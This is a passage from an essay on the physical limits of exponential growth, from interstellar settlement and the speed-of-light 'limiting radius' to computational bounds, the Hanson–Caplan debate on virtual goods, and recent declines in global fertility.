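A delay of two or three thousand years is still valuable. It is longer than most states and religions have lasted, and a very large number of people could live good lives in that time. A Dyson shell as densely populated as Earth is now would hold more than four quintillion (4 × 10¹⁸) people. As long as habitats and factories increased faster than the population, each generation could be richer than the one before.

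The Space Review argues that population pressure probably wouldn't drive people to settle space. If a crowded Earth were poor, it couldn't afford the ships and habitats, and if it were rich enough to build them, most people would be too comfortable to leave. This is a good reason not to expect mass emigration, but a small settlement doesn't require it. Jones expects military and commercial competition to take people into space first.

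Settlement could also protect humanity against a disaster on Earth, such as a large asteroid impact. SpaceX calls this "species-level redundancy". It would work only if the settlers could make their own food, medicines and machine parts, since a colony that depended on Earth would fail soon after deliveries stopped. A self-sufficient colony would give the same protection whether its population grew or stayed constant, so people who want to limit births have as much reason to support it as anyone else.

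None of these benefits would let population keep growing by a constant percentage. Jones, who wants the expansion to continue, accepts that a civilisation using all of the Sun's power would be at a hard limit, and that any further exponential growth would have to happen around other stars.

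## Why the speed of light limits expansion between the stars

Von Hoerner considered a civilisation that had used up its own sun but had perfect technology and ships that travel almost as fast as light. He found that settling other stars would postpone its population problem by only about 500 years, even though the Milky Way contains about 250 billion stars. He credited the reasoning to a private remark by Frank Drake, a fellow radio astronomer.

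To keep the same amount of room per person, a growing population has to keep enlarging the region it has settled. The larger that region becomes, the faster its edge has to move, but nothing can travel faster than light.

### The limiting radius

Suppose people have settled every suitable star inside a sphere of radius R, and the edge of the sphere moves outwards at speed v. Each year they add a thin shell with a volume of 4πR²v. The whole sphere has a volume of (4/3)πR³, so its yearly growth rate is 3v/R. If the population grows at a rate r, the volume has to grow at the same rate, which means

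v = rR/3

At 1% growth, the edge has to move at a tenth of the speed of light when the radius is 30 light years, and at half the speed of light when it is 150. The edge cannot move faster than light, whose speed is c, so expansion falls behind once the radius exceeds

R = 3c/r

The table gives this limiting radius for four growth rates, with an estimate of the number of stars inside it. The estimate uses a density of 0.004 stars per cubic light year, which *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) gives for the Sun's neighbourhood. The last column assumes that people have already filled the solar system and will fill the space around each of the other stars to the same level.

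| Yearly growth | Limiting radius (light years) | Stars inside | Years to fill them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 150 | 57,000 | 550 |
| 1% | 300 | 450,000 | 1,300 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 450 million | 20,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 450 billion | 270,000 |

The last two rows overstate the limit, because the Milky Way is a flat disc only about 1,000 light years thick. Once settlers reach its upper and lower surfaces, they can spread only sideways, and their territory grows with the square of its radius instead of the cube. The limit then becomes 2c/r, or about 2,000 light years at 0.1% growth and 20,000 at 0.01%.

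Growth can continue beyond the limiting radius, but only at a falling rate. If its edge moves outward at the speed of light, a sphere 600 light years in radius grows in volume by 0.5% a year, and one 3,000 light years in radius by 0.1%. If the population kept growing at 1% a year, then 1,000 years after it passed the 300-light-year limit it would be 22,000 times larger in a volume only 81 times larger, so the volume per person would be about 1/270 of what it was at the limit.

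For people far from the edge, room runs out much sooner. Someone born at the centre of a settled sphere 300 light years in radius would have to travel for at least 300 years to reach the place where the nearest empty planets had been when they left. If the edge was moving at the speed of light, it would be another 300 light years away by then. Most worlds would therefore have to hold their populations steady while settlers at the edge were still having large families.

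The anthropologist Finney (1985), in *Exponential Expansion*, describes how this happened on a small scale in the Pacific. Polynesian settlers multiplied quickly on each empty island. When it became crowded, they farmed more intensively and limited births, partly through infanticide. Hawaii's population grew from perhaps a single canoe-load to more than 300,000 in about twelve centuries, or roughly 0.7% a year. Some archaeologists think it then began to fall. The Hawaiians did not sail in search of new islands, and by the time Captain Cook arrived in 1778 they had apparently given up long voyages.

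### Von Hoerner's delay of 500 years

Von Hoerner assumed that population grows 2% a year, which gave him a limiting radius of about 50 parsecs (163 light years). He also assumed that there are 0.06 stars per cubic parsec and that 6% of stars have a habitable planet. By his count, a sphere of that radius held 500,000 stars and 30,000 habitable planets. A population growing at 2% a year takes ln(30,000)/0.02, or about 515 years, to become 30,000 times larger.

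His star count is wrong. A sphere with a radius of 50 parsecs has a volume of about 524,000 cubic parsecs, so at his density it holds about 31,000 stars. He seems to have mistaken the number of cubic parsecs for the number of stars. With the right count, there are only about 1,900 habitable planets, and the delay is ln(1,900)/0.02, or about 377 years.

The mistake made the number of planets sixteen times too large but lengthened the delay by less than 140 years, because the delay depends on the logarithm of that number. Correcting it shortens the delay and so slightly strengthens his conclusion. The conclusion would hold even if every one of the 31,000 stars had a habitable planet, since the delay would then return to his original estimate of about 500 years.

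Later astronomical data are more favorable to von Hoerner's figure. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (Mullan and Haqq-Misra, 2018) uses a density of 0.14 stars per cubic parsec and 0.2 Earthlike worlds per star, which gives nearly 15,000 planets in von Hoerner's sphere and a delay of 480 years. Using more recent population growth rates of 0.87% to 1.23% a year, the paper estimates that people could settle on the order of 100,000 worlds within 70 to 100 parsecs in 800 to 1,400 years.

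Eric Drexler, the American engineer who popularised molecular nanotechnology, made the same argument in *Engines of Creation* (1986), as Bostrom's Transhumanist FAQ later did. He wrote that "exponential growth will outrun cubic growth as easily as it would linear", in a passage reprinted in Foresight Institute's *The Cassandra Prophecy*. Although Drexler had great confidence in future technology, he estimated that unchecked growth would overrun the available resources in "one or two thousand years at most".

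Drexler's estimate is about right for growth of 2% a year, which was close to the actual rate when he wrote. At 2%, people would need all of the Sun's energy after 1,530 years, and the other stars within the limiting radius would last them another 550 years. At 1%, the two periods total more than 4,300 years, so his upper limit is too low for slower growth.

### Slower ships

Real ships would travel well below the speed of light, which would shrink the limiting radius in the same proportion. Von Hoerner thought the best available design was one of Freeman Dyson's, in which hydrogen bombs explode one at a time behind a ship and push it to a thirtieth of the speed of light. At 2% growth, such ships would have a limiting radius of 5 light years, which contains no stars except those of the Alpha Centauri system. Von Hoerner guessed that the nearest pleasant planets were 18 light years away. During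 the 540-year voyage there, the population back home would grow about 49,000-fold.

Wiley considers ships that travel at a tenth of the speed of light. Colonists need a few decades after each voyage to build the next ships, so the edge of the settled region advances at only about half that speed. At 1% population growth, the limiting radius is 15 light years. Only 52 stars lie within that distance, and filling the space around all of them would take about 400 years. If the edge moved at 1% of the speed of light, the limiting radius would be 3 light years, which is less than the distance to the nearest star. Wiley concludes that by this reasoning interstellar travel gives hardly any relief from population growth, even at the start.

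Wiley takes the idea of a limiting radius from Colin McInnes, an engineer who called it the "light cage" in 2002. McInnes also found a radius of 300 light years at 1% growth, but he calculated that a civilisation would take 8,000 years to reach it. The time is so long because he started with a sphere the size of the Earth and kept the number of people per cubic kilometre constant as it expanded, which would mean filling the space between stars as densely as a planet. There isn't nearly enough matter for that, so the much shorter times that come from counting stars or planets are more realistic.

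### Whether a civilisation could still fill the galaxy

The limit on growth might help explain why nobody has found signs of other civilisations. Ships much slower than light could cross the Milky Way in one million to a hundred million years, and its disc is about ten billion years old. If intelligent life is common, some civilisation should have settled the whole galaxy long ago. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox.

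*The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (Haqq-Misra and Baum, 2009) suggests that exponential growth may be unsustainable for any intelligent species. Civilisations that tried it would have collapsed or slowed down, and the slower ones might not have reached us yet. Our failure to find other civilisations would then be evidence only against those that keep growing exponentially. *The Grass of the Universe* (2024) praises the proposal for questioning an assumption based on a single example, humanity's own expansion.

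According to the paper, the silence makes it more likely that humanity must adopt slower growth to avoid collapse, but does not prove it. For instance, growth might be safe until a civilisation has filled its solar system, or someone might be the first to sustain it.

Dutil and Dumas (2009), in *Sustainability*, are more pessimistic. They calculate that if energy use grows by 2% a year, people will need the entire energy output of the Milky Way in 2,729 years. Growth could not continue at that rate for so long, because even at the speed of light people could travel only 2,729 light years by then, and the galaxy is about 100,000 light years across. They infer that a civilisation must stop growing within a few hundred years. They expect most civilisations to exhaust their resources and die out within that time. The survivors will have stopped growing and will feel little pressure to settle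 other stars.

Their timetable is good evidence that growth must stop, but it doesn't show that a civilisation must then collapse or would stay at home. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) argues that such arguments wrongly equate population growth within a civilisation with the spread of settlements across the galaxy. Every settled world could keep its population constant and still send out a ship every thousand years. McInnes himself accepted that a civilisation which allowed rapid growth only at its edge could fill the galaxy in a few million years.

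Wiley adds that so few people could travel between stars that one world's overcrowding would hardly affect its neighbours. When Easter Island's society collapsed, no other island's society collapsed with it. So I don't see the speed limit alone as a reason to expect an empty galaxy.

Settlement could also be very slow. In *Galactic Civilizations* (1978, published in a journal in 1981), Newman and Sagan treated it as diffusion, like a gas spreading through a room. In their models, more people emigrate as their worlds become crowded, and the local environment limits how many can live on each world. The speed of the frontier then depends mainly on how quickly new colonies fill up, and much less on the speed of the ships. According to *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019), they found that with very low population growth, filling the galaxy could take about as long as the galaxy has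 existed, or longer.

Suppose, as a simplification, that each colony starts with 10,000 people, sends out ships only when it has a billion, and settles a new star 10 light years further on. If the population grows 1% a year, each colony takes about 1,150 years to reach a billion, and the 10,000 steps needed to cross the galaxy take 11.5 million years, plus travelling time. At 0.001% a year, the same steps take 11.5 billion years.

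This result assumes that only crowded worlds send out settlers. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* reports the criticism that population pressure probably does not explain most human migrations, and that leaving for another star would hardly relieve crowding. *Why SETI Will Fail* (2019) argues that good telescopes would let a civilisation choose distant planets in advance, so it would not have to settle 200,000 planetary systems before reaching one 200 light years away, as Newman and Sagan supposed. Explorers, refugees or self-copying machines could therefore cross the galaxy much faster, but they would not be doing so to find room for a growing population.

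### Why the reachable universe is finite

Space settlers could spread to galaxies beyond the Milky Way, but their territory could not keep growing with the cube of time for ever, because the universe is expanding and the expansion is speeding up. In the distant future, the distances between far-apart galaxies will grow exponentially, doubling about every 11 billion years.

On a map that stretches as the universe expands, each galaxy stays at the same point. A ship travelling at a constant speed crosses less of this map each year. Once distances double at regular intervals, the ship covers half as much of the map in each interval as in the one before. The total distance it can cover on the map is therefore finite, even if it travels for ever, just as 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … never exceeds 2.

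*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) calculates how far ships could get if they left now. The table gives distances as they are today.

| Launch speed | Greatest distance (billion light years) | Bright galaxies within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 4.0 | 116 million |
| 80% of light speed | 7.6 | 762 million |
| 99% of light speed | 13.3 | 4.1 billion |

Even the fastest of these ships could reach only about 2.4% of the 170 billion bright galaxies in the observable universe. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that about six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to launch small self-copying probes towards every galaxy within reach, so a lack of energy is not the obstacle.

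Because the light now reaching Earth from distant galaxies left them long ago, astronomers can see many galaxies that nobody will ever be able to visit. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure photograph of distant space, are already too far away for light leaving them today ever to reach us.

Cubic growth therefore also has a limit. If each of the 4.1 billion reachable galaxies has as many stars as the Milky Way, they contain about 10²¹ stars in total. A population that had filled one solar system and grew by 1% a year would fill the systems around all those stars in about 4,800 years, if it could reach them in time.

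### Faster-than-light travel and wormholes

Foresight Institute's *Limits and Downsides* distinguishes the limits of a period's technology from those set by natural law, and puts the speed of light in the second group. It also recalls that learned people once dismissed heavier-than-air flight and trips to the Moon. Physicists may not have discovered every law of nature, but the evidence for the light-speed limit is strong. As particle accelerators give protons more energy, the protons get closer to the speed of light without reaching it.

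Even if people could travel instantly to any star, exponential growth would not last much longer. At 1% growth, a population that had filled the solar system would fill the Milky Way in 2,600 years. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that the visible universe has about 5 × 10²² stars, and the same population would fill the space around all of them in 5,200 years.

If the universe is infinite, people who could travel at any speed might never run out of stars. A higher speed limit would not be enough, because the required speed, rR/3, grows in proportion to the radius. At 1% annual population growth, it doubles about every 208 years, so ships would have to keep doubling their speed forever.

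Wormholes are hypothetical tunnels that would connect distant parts of space. Einstein's theory of gravity allows them, but keeping one open for travel would take a form of negative energy that nobody knows how to produce in the necessary amounts. In the usual proposal, someone must also carry one end of the tunnel to its destination on an ordinary ship. Time passes slowly on a ship that travels close to the speed of light, so people who stepped through the tunnel could arrive after far fewer years than light would need. This would get around the limit of 3c/r, but the number of stars would remain the same. To sustain exponential growth, wormholes would have to reach territory that kept doubling, such as an endless supply of other universes, and there is no evidence that they could.

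### Growth slow enough to fit

A better objection is that a population can grow for a very long time if it grows slowly enough. At 0.01% a year, it would double every 6,900 years and could spread through a large part of the galaxy before light speed limited its growth. To keep growing at a steady rate as far as Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy at 2.5 million light years away, it could grow by only about 0.0001% a year.

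The finite number of reachable stars limits average population growth to an even lower rate over longer periods. A population that used all the energy of 10²¹ stars like the Sun would be about 10³⁴ times as large as today's. Reaching that size over ten billion years would take average growth of eight parts in a billion each year. At that rate, a population of 8.3 billion would grow by about 65 people in the first year, an increase that now takes 30 seconds.

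This objection is sound, but those who raise it accept that growth must slow down. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017) likewise argues from physics that exponential growth at anything like today's rates must end relatively soon. Those who rely on technology can still argue that people will go on settling new worlds for billions of years, but they can claim that births will never need a limit only if people happen to have small enough families without one.

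Growth of 1% a year and growth of 0.01% a year require only modestly different family sizes. With thirty years between generations and few early deaths, the first requires about 2.8 children per woman and the second about 2.106, barely above the 2.1 that keeps a population constant. Mullan and Haqq-Misra note that some population projections imply families will settle at 2.1 or fewer by choice. If so, population growth sets no deadline for reaching the stars.

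## Whether better use of matter could replace expansion

The speed of light limits how much matter people can reach, but not how well they use it. A 200-gram phone can replace a camera, a shelf of maps, a record collection and a computer that would once have filled a room. If people kept getting more out of every gram, the economy might go on growing exponentially even though settled territory grew only with the cube of time. They could use the gain to live better, support more people, or both.

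### Hanson's count of atoms

The economist Robin Hanson tested this idea in a September 2009 blog post, "Limits to Growth". He supposed that the world economy would keep doubling every fifteen years, roughly its pace at the time, for 10,000 years. Those 667 doublings would multiply the economy by 10²⁰⁰. He estimated that the Milky Way contains about 10⁷⁰ atoms. The galaxy holds most of the matter within a million light years, which is much further than anyone could travel in 10,000 years.

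Each atom would therefore have to support 10¹³⁰ economies the size of today's. Assuming ten billion people per economy, Hanson described this as 10¹⁴⁰ people per atom at today's standard of living, one person per atom living 10¹⁴⁰ times better, or some mixture. The Center on Long-Term Risk calculates that after only 3,000 years, every atom in the galaxy would have to support one person at today's standard. Faster growth would reach the limit sooner. Hanson has suggested that the economy may one day double every week or two. At one doubling every fifteen days, the 667 doublings would take 27 years.

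His count of atoms is probably too high. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, estimate that ordinary matter makes up only about 6.5% of the galaxy's mass, or roughly 10⁶⁸ atoms. But with a hundred times fewer atoms, the economy would lose only seven doublings, or about 100 years of growth.

Holden Karnofsky (2021), in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, defends a version of the argument with slower growth. At 2% a year, the economy would be 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size after 8,200 years, so each atom in the galaxy would have to support several economies as large as today's. Karnofsky imagines that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person enjoying a whole year of such seconds. An economy growing at 2% would have to produce that much value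 after about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky's own figure is 9,150, because he puts ten times too many seconds in a year.) By year 10,000, each person's year would have to be some 300 million times better still.

A reader of Karnofsky's original essay objected that output per atom is an arbitrary measure. Dividing Jeff Bezos's fortune by his 78 organs gives nearly $3 billion each, but we learn nothing from this about what an organ can do. Karnofsky accepts that he has not proved such growth impossible, but asks why anyone should expect a trend only a couple of centuries old to last another 10,000 years. He thinks that if people learned how to arrange matter for the most value, they would approach the limit quickly rather than at 2% a year.

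### Caplan's virtual goods

Hanson's post was a reply to fellow economist Bryan Caplan, who argued on Econlib (2009) that "Economics is about value, not matter." Caplan expected working virtual reality within a century and asked why growth of 1% or even 10% a year could not then continue forever inside simulations. Everyone could be emperor of a simulated universe, which is impossible in the real one. The simulation would not have to reproduce every atom accurately, as long as people accepted virtual goods in place of real ones.

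Caplan answered Hanson's count of the atoms with a thought experiment on Econlib. He imagined a universe containing one person and one very good virtual reality machine, in which whatever the person thinks happens. If that person finds virtual reality a good substitute for the real thing, Caplan asked, why not say that his standard of living is infinitely higher than ours?

Hanson replied by asking what a life 10¹⁴⁰ times better would have to be like. He imagined someone living at subsistence, whose satisfaction rises with the square root of income. This person can either accept a guaranteed rise to today's average income, about twenty times subsistence, or gamble on an income of 10¹⁴⁰ times subsistence. They should take the gamble even if they win only when 69 ten-sided dice all come up 1. Hanson did not believe virtual reality could ever be good enough to justify those odds.

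His example depends heavily on the square root, but economists often assume that each doubling of income adds the same satisfaction. On that assumption, the person would agree to roll two dice but not three, and the huge income would add only about 108 times as much satisfaction as the average one. This makes Caplan's position more plausible, because incomes could grow by enormous factors without anyone's life becoming unimaginably good.

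Prices are a greater problem for him. If virtual goods made up almost all of everyone's income, one person could buy all the matter and energy within reach for a tiny part of their income. But the simulations run on matter and energy, so other buyers would bid up the price until it was no longer a tiny part of that person's income.

### Whether finite matter means finite value

The philosopher Toby Ord questioned another step in a comment under one of Hanson's posts. Physicists generally think that a limited region of space can be in only a finite number of distinguishable states. One of those states must be the most valuable, which seems to set a maximum on the region's value. Ord replied that the finite number of states is a conjecture, though probably true. He said that even if it is true, nobody knows how high the maximum is or how fast it rises with the size of the region, and that some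 arrangements of matter might have infinite value.

Sandberg and Manheim answer the point about infinite value by considering people's choices. Suppose someone thinks a banana is infinitely better than a blueberry, so no number of blueberries could make up for losing one banana. The Milky Way has enough mass for fewer than 10⁴⁶ blueberries, so this person would make exactly the same choices if they valued a banana at 10⁴⁶ blueberries. A finite value is therefore enough to describe their choices.

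Ord's point about the unknown maximum is harder to answer. Each additional bit of storage doubles the number of possible states, so fewer than 3,000 bits have 10⁸⁶⁰ possible states, which is also how many times larger an economy would become after 100,000 years of 2% annual growth. Counting states therefore rules out endless growth, but not very long periods of growth. A tighter limit requires a guess about how much value people could produce. Sandberg and Manheim suppose that the galaxy's entire mass immediately becomes human beings, each producing 10¹⁰⁰ dollars' worth of goods a year. Even then, growth over 100,000 years would average only about 0.3% a year.

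### How much a kilogram can compute

Physicists can calculate the most computing an atom could do, though nobody can do the same for the value it could have. Virtual worlds have to run on physical matter, so the limit on computing also limits how large and detailed they can be.

In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed a limit on storage. If a sphere has radius R and contains energy E, including the energy equivalent of its mass, the number of bits it can hold is at most

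I = 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

where c is the speed of light and ħ, the reduced Planck constant, is about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. For a kilogram of matter in a litre of space, the limit is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Storing more requires more space or more energy, and too much energy in one place collapses into a black hole. If settlers spread at a constant speed and found matter evenly distributed, R would grow with time and E with its cube, so the limit would grow as t⁴, which is faster than their territory but still slower than exponential growth.

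Lloyd, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes a limit on speed as well in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. A system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ simple logical operations per second, because a system with less energy takes longer to change from one distinguishable state to another. Dividing the work among many processors does not raise the total. Lloyd calculated what these laws would allow a one-kilogram, one-litre computer to do.

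| One-kilogram computer | Bits stored | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop in 2000 | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ |
| Ordinary matter with one bit per atom | 10²⁵ | 10⁴⁰ |
| All its mass turned into energy | 2 × 10³¹ | 5 × 10⁵⁰ |

Nobody is likely to build the machine in the last row. Its memory would be a plasma at nearly 600 million degrees. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, correcting the errors would take about as much power as the Sun gives out.

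The last machine is about 10⁴⁰ times as fast as the laptop. Lloyd estimated that computers would close this gap in 250 years if their speed kept doubling every two years. If the economy's value rose in proportion to its computing power, growth of 2% a year would use up the same improvement in about 4,650 years.

### Szabo's photons

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for his work on digital contracts, thought Hanson was wrong to count atoms, because atoms are a wasteful use of energy. He proposed that an advanced civilisation could store information in photons, the particles of light, and process it with electrons and their antiparticles. A photon can have a vast number of frequencies, so Szabo estimated that it could store at least 10³⁰ bits.

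This estimate is much too high. Storing n bits in the choice of a frequency requires 2ⁿ distinguishable frequencies, so even a photon with 10³⁰ possible frequencies would store only about 100 bits. Photons could still store much more than atoms. The energy in one proton would make over 300 million photons of blue light. At 100 bits each, they would store more than 30 billion times as much as an atom that holds one bit.

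Nobody knows how to turn protons into light, and Szabo acknowledged that it might be impossible. Reading the memory would also be slow, because measuring a photon's frequency more precisely takes longer. He concluded that if people's descendants kept competing to reproduce, photons would only postpone Malthus's problem. At 1% growth a year, a population would use up a 30-billion-fold gain in about 2,400 years and a 10³⁰-fold gain in about 6,900 years.

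### How much the universe can compute

In *Universal Limits on Computation*, the physicists Krauss and Starkman calculate how much information a civilisation could process in its entire future. They imagine that it sends out machines at nearly the speed of light to turn matter into energy and beam the energy home. Because the expansion of the universe is speeding up, energy from beyond a certain distance would never arrive, and the rest would weaken on the way. The civilisation could collect at most about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules.

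A universe whose expansion keeps speeding up never cools below a few times 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero. Erasing a bit at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. Dividing the available energy by this minimum gives a limit of 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits. That is about 400 doublings of a single bit, so if computing doubled every eighteen months, it would reach the limit within 600 years. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* gives a coincidentally similar number, 10¹²⁰, for the operations the universe could have performed since it began.

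Freeman Dyson hoped that life could think forever on a finite supply of energy. As the universe cooled, its inhabitants would hibernate for longer and longer periods and think more slowly in between, so that each thought used less energy than the last. According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), this plan fails if the expansion keeps accelerating, although Dyson argued that minds could avoid the objections if they were analogue rather than digital. Another possibility is reversible computing, in which a machine never erases information and so avoids the minimum energy use that erasure requires. Krauss and Starkman replied that any sophisticated mind would need to erase information, and Lloyd notes that computers also have to do so to correct their errors.

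The limit of 10¹²⁰ bits holds only if dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, stays constant. Some recent galaxy surveys hint that it is weakening. If the acceleration stopped, people might be able to keep collecting matter for much longer, though not at an exponential rate.

### Richer people and more people

Caplan's argument is about how well each person lives. There is no obvious limit to how much someone might value an experience, but the number of people is limited because every mind has to be made of matter. Robert Wiblin pointed out in a comment on Caplan's first post that without further expansion, the number of people one can support eventually levels off.

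However, a mind might need much less matter than a human body. According to *Will recent advances in AI result in a paradigm shift in Astrobiology* (2019), a brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each connected to thousands of synapses. A mind running on a computer would need up to about 10¹⁵ bits if each synapse took one bit. At one bit per carbon atom, it would weigh 20 billionths of a gram. Copies of the same mind could save space by sharing common memories, but each would need some bits of its own to differ from the rest. For N people, that is about log₂N bits each, or 233 bits for 10⁷⁰ people.

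The table shows how long population growth could continue from today's 8.3 billion under increasingly generous assumptions. The second row assumes that each mind erases 10¹⁵ bits a second at three degrees above absolute zero, which would take about 30 billionths of a watt, compared with about 20 watts for a human brain.

| Assumption | Largest population | Years at 1% | Years at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
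| All the solar system's matter becomes human bodies | 3 × 10²⁸ | 4,300 | 43,000 |
| Digital minds use all the Sun's power | 10³⁴ | 5,500 | 55,000 |
| Digital minds use all the solar system's atoms | 10⁴² | 7,400 | 74,000 |
| Digital minds use all the galaxy's atoms | 10⁵⁵ | 10,400 | 104,000 |
| Every atom in the galaxy is a person | 10⁷⁰ | 13,800 | 138,000 |
| One person for every bit in Krauss and Starkman's limit | 10¹²⁰ | 25,400 | 254,000 |

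At 1% growth, settlers could not reach most of the galaxy in time to use its atoms, so population growth would have to slow sooner than the last three rows suggest. Running minds more slowly would let more of them share the same power, but each would still take up memory.

People in virtual worlds would also have to choose between richer lives and more lives. Another reader of Caplan's post pointed out that computing power used to run additional minds can't be used to improve the simulations of existing ones. If minds kept multiplying exponentially, each one's share of computing power would eventually fall to the minimum it needs to run, the equivalent of a subsistence income. The economist Tyler Cowen suggested in the same discussion that virtual people might be the easiest thing to produce in a virtual economy, since someone could copy them like software. Caplan's example would then support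 Hanson's view that incomes will fall once population can grow faster than the economy.

Caplan is also well known for encouraging people to have more children, so one reader found his thought experiment odd. If a single person in a machine can enjoy unlimited wealth, the economy can keep growing without more births.

Improvements in computing would do much more for each person if the population stopped growing. If computers became 10⁴⁰ times as powerful and the population stayed at 8.3 billion, each person could have 10⁴⁰ times as much computing power as now. If the population instead grew by 1% a year, after about 9,200 years each person would have no more computing power than people have today.

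## Falling birth rates and the end of growth without compulsion

Calculations of when people will outgrow the Earth, the Sun or the galaxy assume that population keeps growing by a constant percentage, which it has not done for the past sixty years. *Demographic Transitions* (Fernández-Villaverde and Guner, 2026) puts today's growth rate below 1% a year, less than half its peak in the 1960s. The number of births each year has also begun to fall. China's birth limits contributed to this, but families shrank almost everywhere, including in countries that never had such laws. If the trend continues, growth will end this century because couples choose to have fewer children.

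### The demographic transition

The demographic transition, the shift from high death and birth rates to low ones, usually begins when better food, clean water and medicine reduce deaths. Couples keep having as many children as before, so population grows quickly. A few decades later, people begin to have fewer children, and growth slows. In a country with 40 births and 32 deaths a year per thousand people, population grows by 0.8% a year. If deaths fall to 12, growth rises to 2.8%, and if births then also fall to 12, growth stops.

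Fernández-Villaverde and Guner use birth and death rates for 186 countries over more than 250 years. For each country, they estimate when each rate began and stopped falling, and how fast it fell.

| Country | Death rate begins to fall | Birth rate begins to fall | Yearly fall in births per thousand people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 1793 | 1884 | 0.36 |
| Denmark | 1834 | 1886 | 0.20 |
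| Brazil | 1852 | 1956 | 0.58 |
| Turkey | 1917 | 1959 | 0.61 |
| Ethiopia | 1918 | 1994 | 0.69 |

(The dates at which death rates began to fall in Brazil, Turkey and Ethiopia are extrapolations from later records.)

By these estimates, Britain's death rate began to fall five years before Malthus published his essay, and its birth rate did not start falling for another 91 years. This supports Devereaux's view that Malthus mistook a single burst of growth for a permanent condition.

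Later transitions have been faster and have started at very different levels of income. Among countries with similar incomes, birth rates were more likely to start falling where they had already fallen in geographically or culturally close countries. Families can shrink before a country becomes rich, because people also learn from their neighbours about contraception and having fewer children.

### Why families became smaller

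Economists have several good explanations for the fall from six or seven children per woman to about two. Where a third of children die young, a couple who want two surviving children need three births on average, and anxious parents may have more. Children on a farm earn their keep, whereas city children cost money for many years, as More points out in *Superlongevity Without Overpopulation*. When women can earn good wages, time spent on childcare costs the family more. Contraception helps couples limit their families to the size they want. According to Vogl, an economist who reviewed this research, scholars disagree less about these explanations than they did fifty years ago.

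The further fall from two children per woman towards one is harder to explain. The United States already had contraception, a service economy and many working women in 2000, when its fertility was close to two. It is now 1.57. Thompson interviewed Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*. Fernández-Villaverde gave most weight to changing social norms, which phones and social media spread. He said that young women with their own jobs see how couples live elsewhere and refuse marriages in which they would do all the housework. He also mentioned the price of housing and the long, expensive education that parents now think a child needs.

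Fernández-Villaverde was more doubtful in *Terra Incognita* (2026), a paper he wrote with Patrick Norrick of Northwestern University. They think smartphones have accelerated the decline more than caused it. They find the effect of housing unclear, because high prices make renters poorer but owners richer. They still consider changing norms a possible cause, mostly by elimination. They suggest that modern life itself may be the cause, since large organisations and formal qualifications make it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* offers a simpler partial explanation, that birth control is harder to obtain in practice than it looks, so its effects may still be spreading.

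The cause of low fertility affects how long it will last. In the Malthusian trap, higher incomes would lead to larger families until the population recovered. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find nothing in a modern economy that would push fertility back to 2.1. If prosperity now leads to smaller families, a population can keep shrinking while its members stay rich.

### Population momentum and the UN projection

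Population keeps growing for decades after fertility falls to replacement level, because there are many young people and few old ones. Demographers call this population momentum. Suppose a country has one million grandparents, two million parents and two million children, and every couple now has just enough children to replace themselves. When the grandparents die, two million newborns take their place, so the population rises from five million to six million.

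In the central projection of the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, world population peaks at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and falls to 10.2 billion by 2100. The UN puts the probability of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. It expects population momentum to account for 79% of the growth up to 2054, or about 1.4 billion people. Women had 2.3 children on average in 2024, one fewer than in 1990, and more than a quarter of the world's people lived in countries whose populations had already peaked. The UN often revises its projections every two years, but its population division still listed the 2024 edition as its main report in September 2026.

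### Below replacement in 2026

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick argue that the UN's figures are out of date. They estimate that women now have at most 2.19 children on average, below the UN's projection of 2.23 for 2026. They put the global replacement rate at about 2.2 rather than 2.1, because more children die young in poor countries and unusually many newborns are boys in some countries. Humanity is therefore probably below replacement for the first time.

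*Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time* explains that the date is uncertain because the estimates differ by only a few hundredths of a child, less than the possible error in the statistics. Fernández-Villaverde told Thompson that the world had probably fallen below replacement fertility in 2023. A year or two either way makes no practical difference if fertility keeps falling.

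The evidence that fertility will keep falling comes from data on 236 countries and territories between 1950 and 2023. Two economists separated each country's fertility into a part that moves with the rest of the world and a national trend. The worldwide part peaked in 1978. Of the national trends, 219 are falling and none has levelled off. Poor and middle-income countries, and poorer and less educated women, account for much of the fall. In 2025, fertility was about 0.87 children per woman in Thailand, 1.01 in Colombia and 1.35 in Iran.

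*Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect world population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056 if these trends continue. That peak is nearly three decades earlier and 1.3 billion people lower than in the UN's central projection. It is close to the UN's low projection, in which women have about half a child fewer than in the central one and population peaks at 8.95 billion in 2053.

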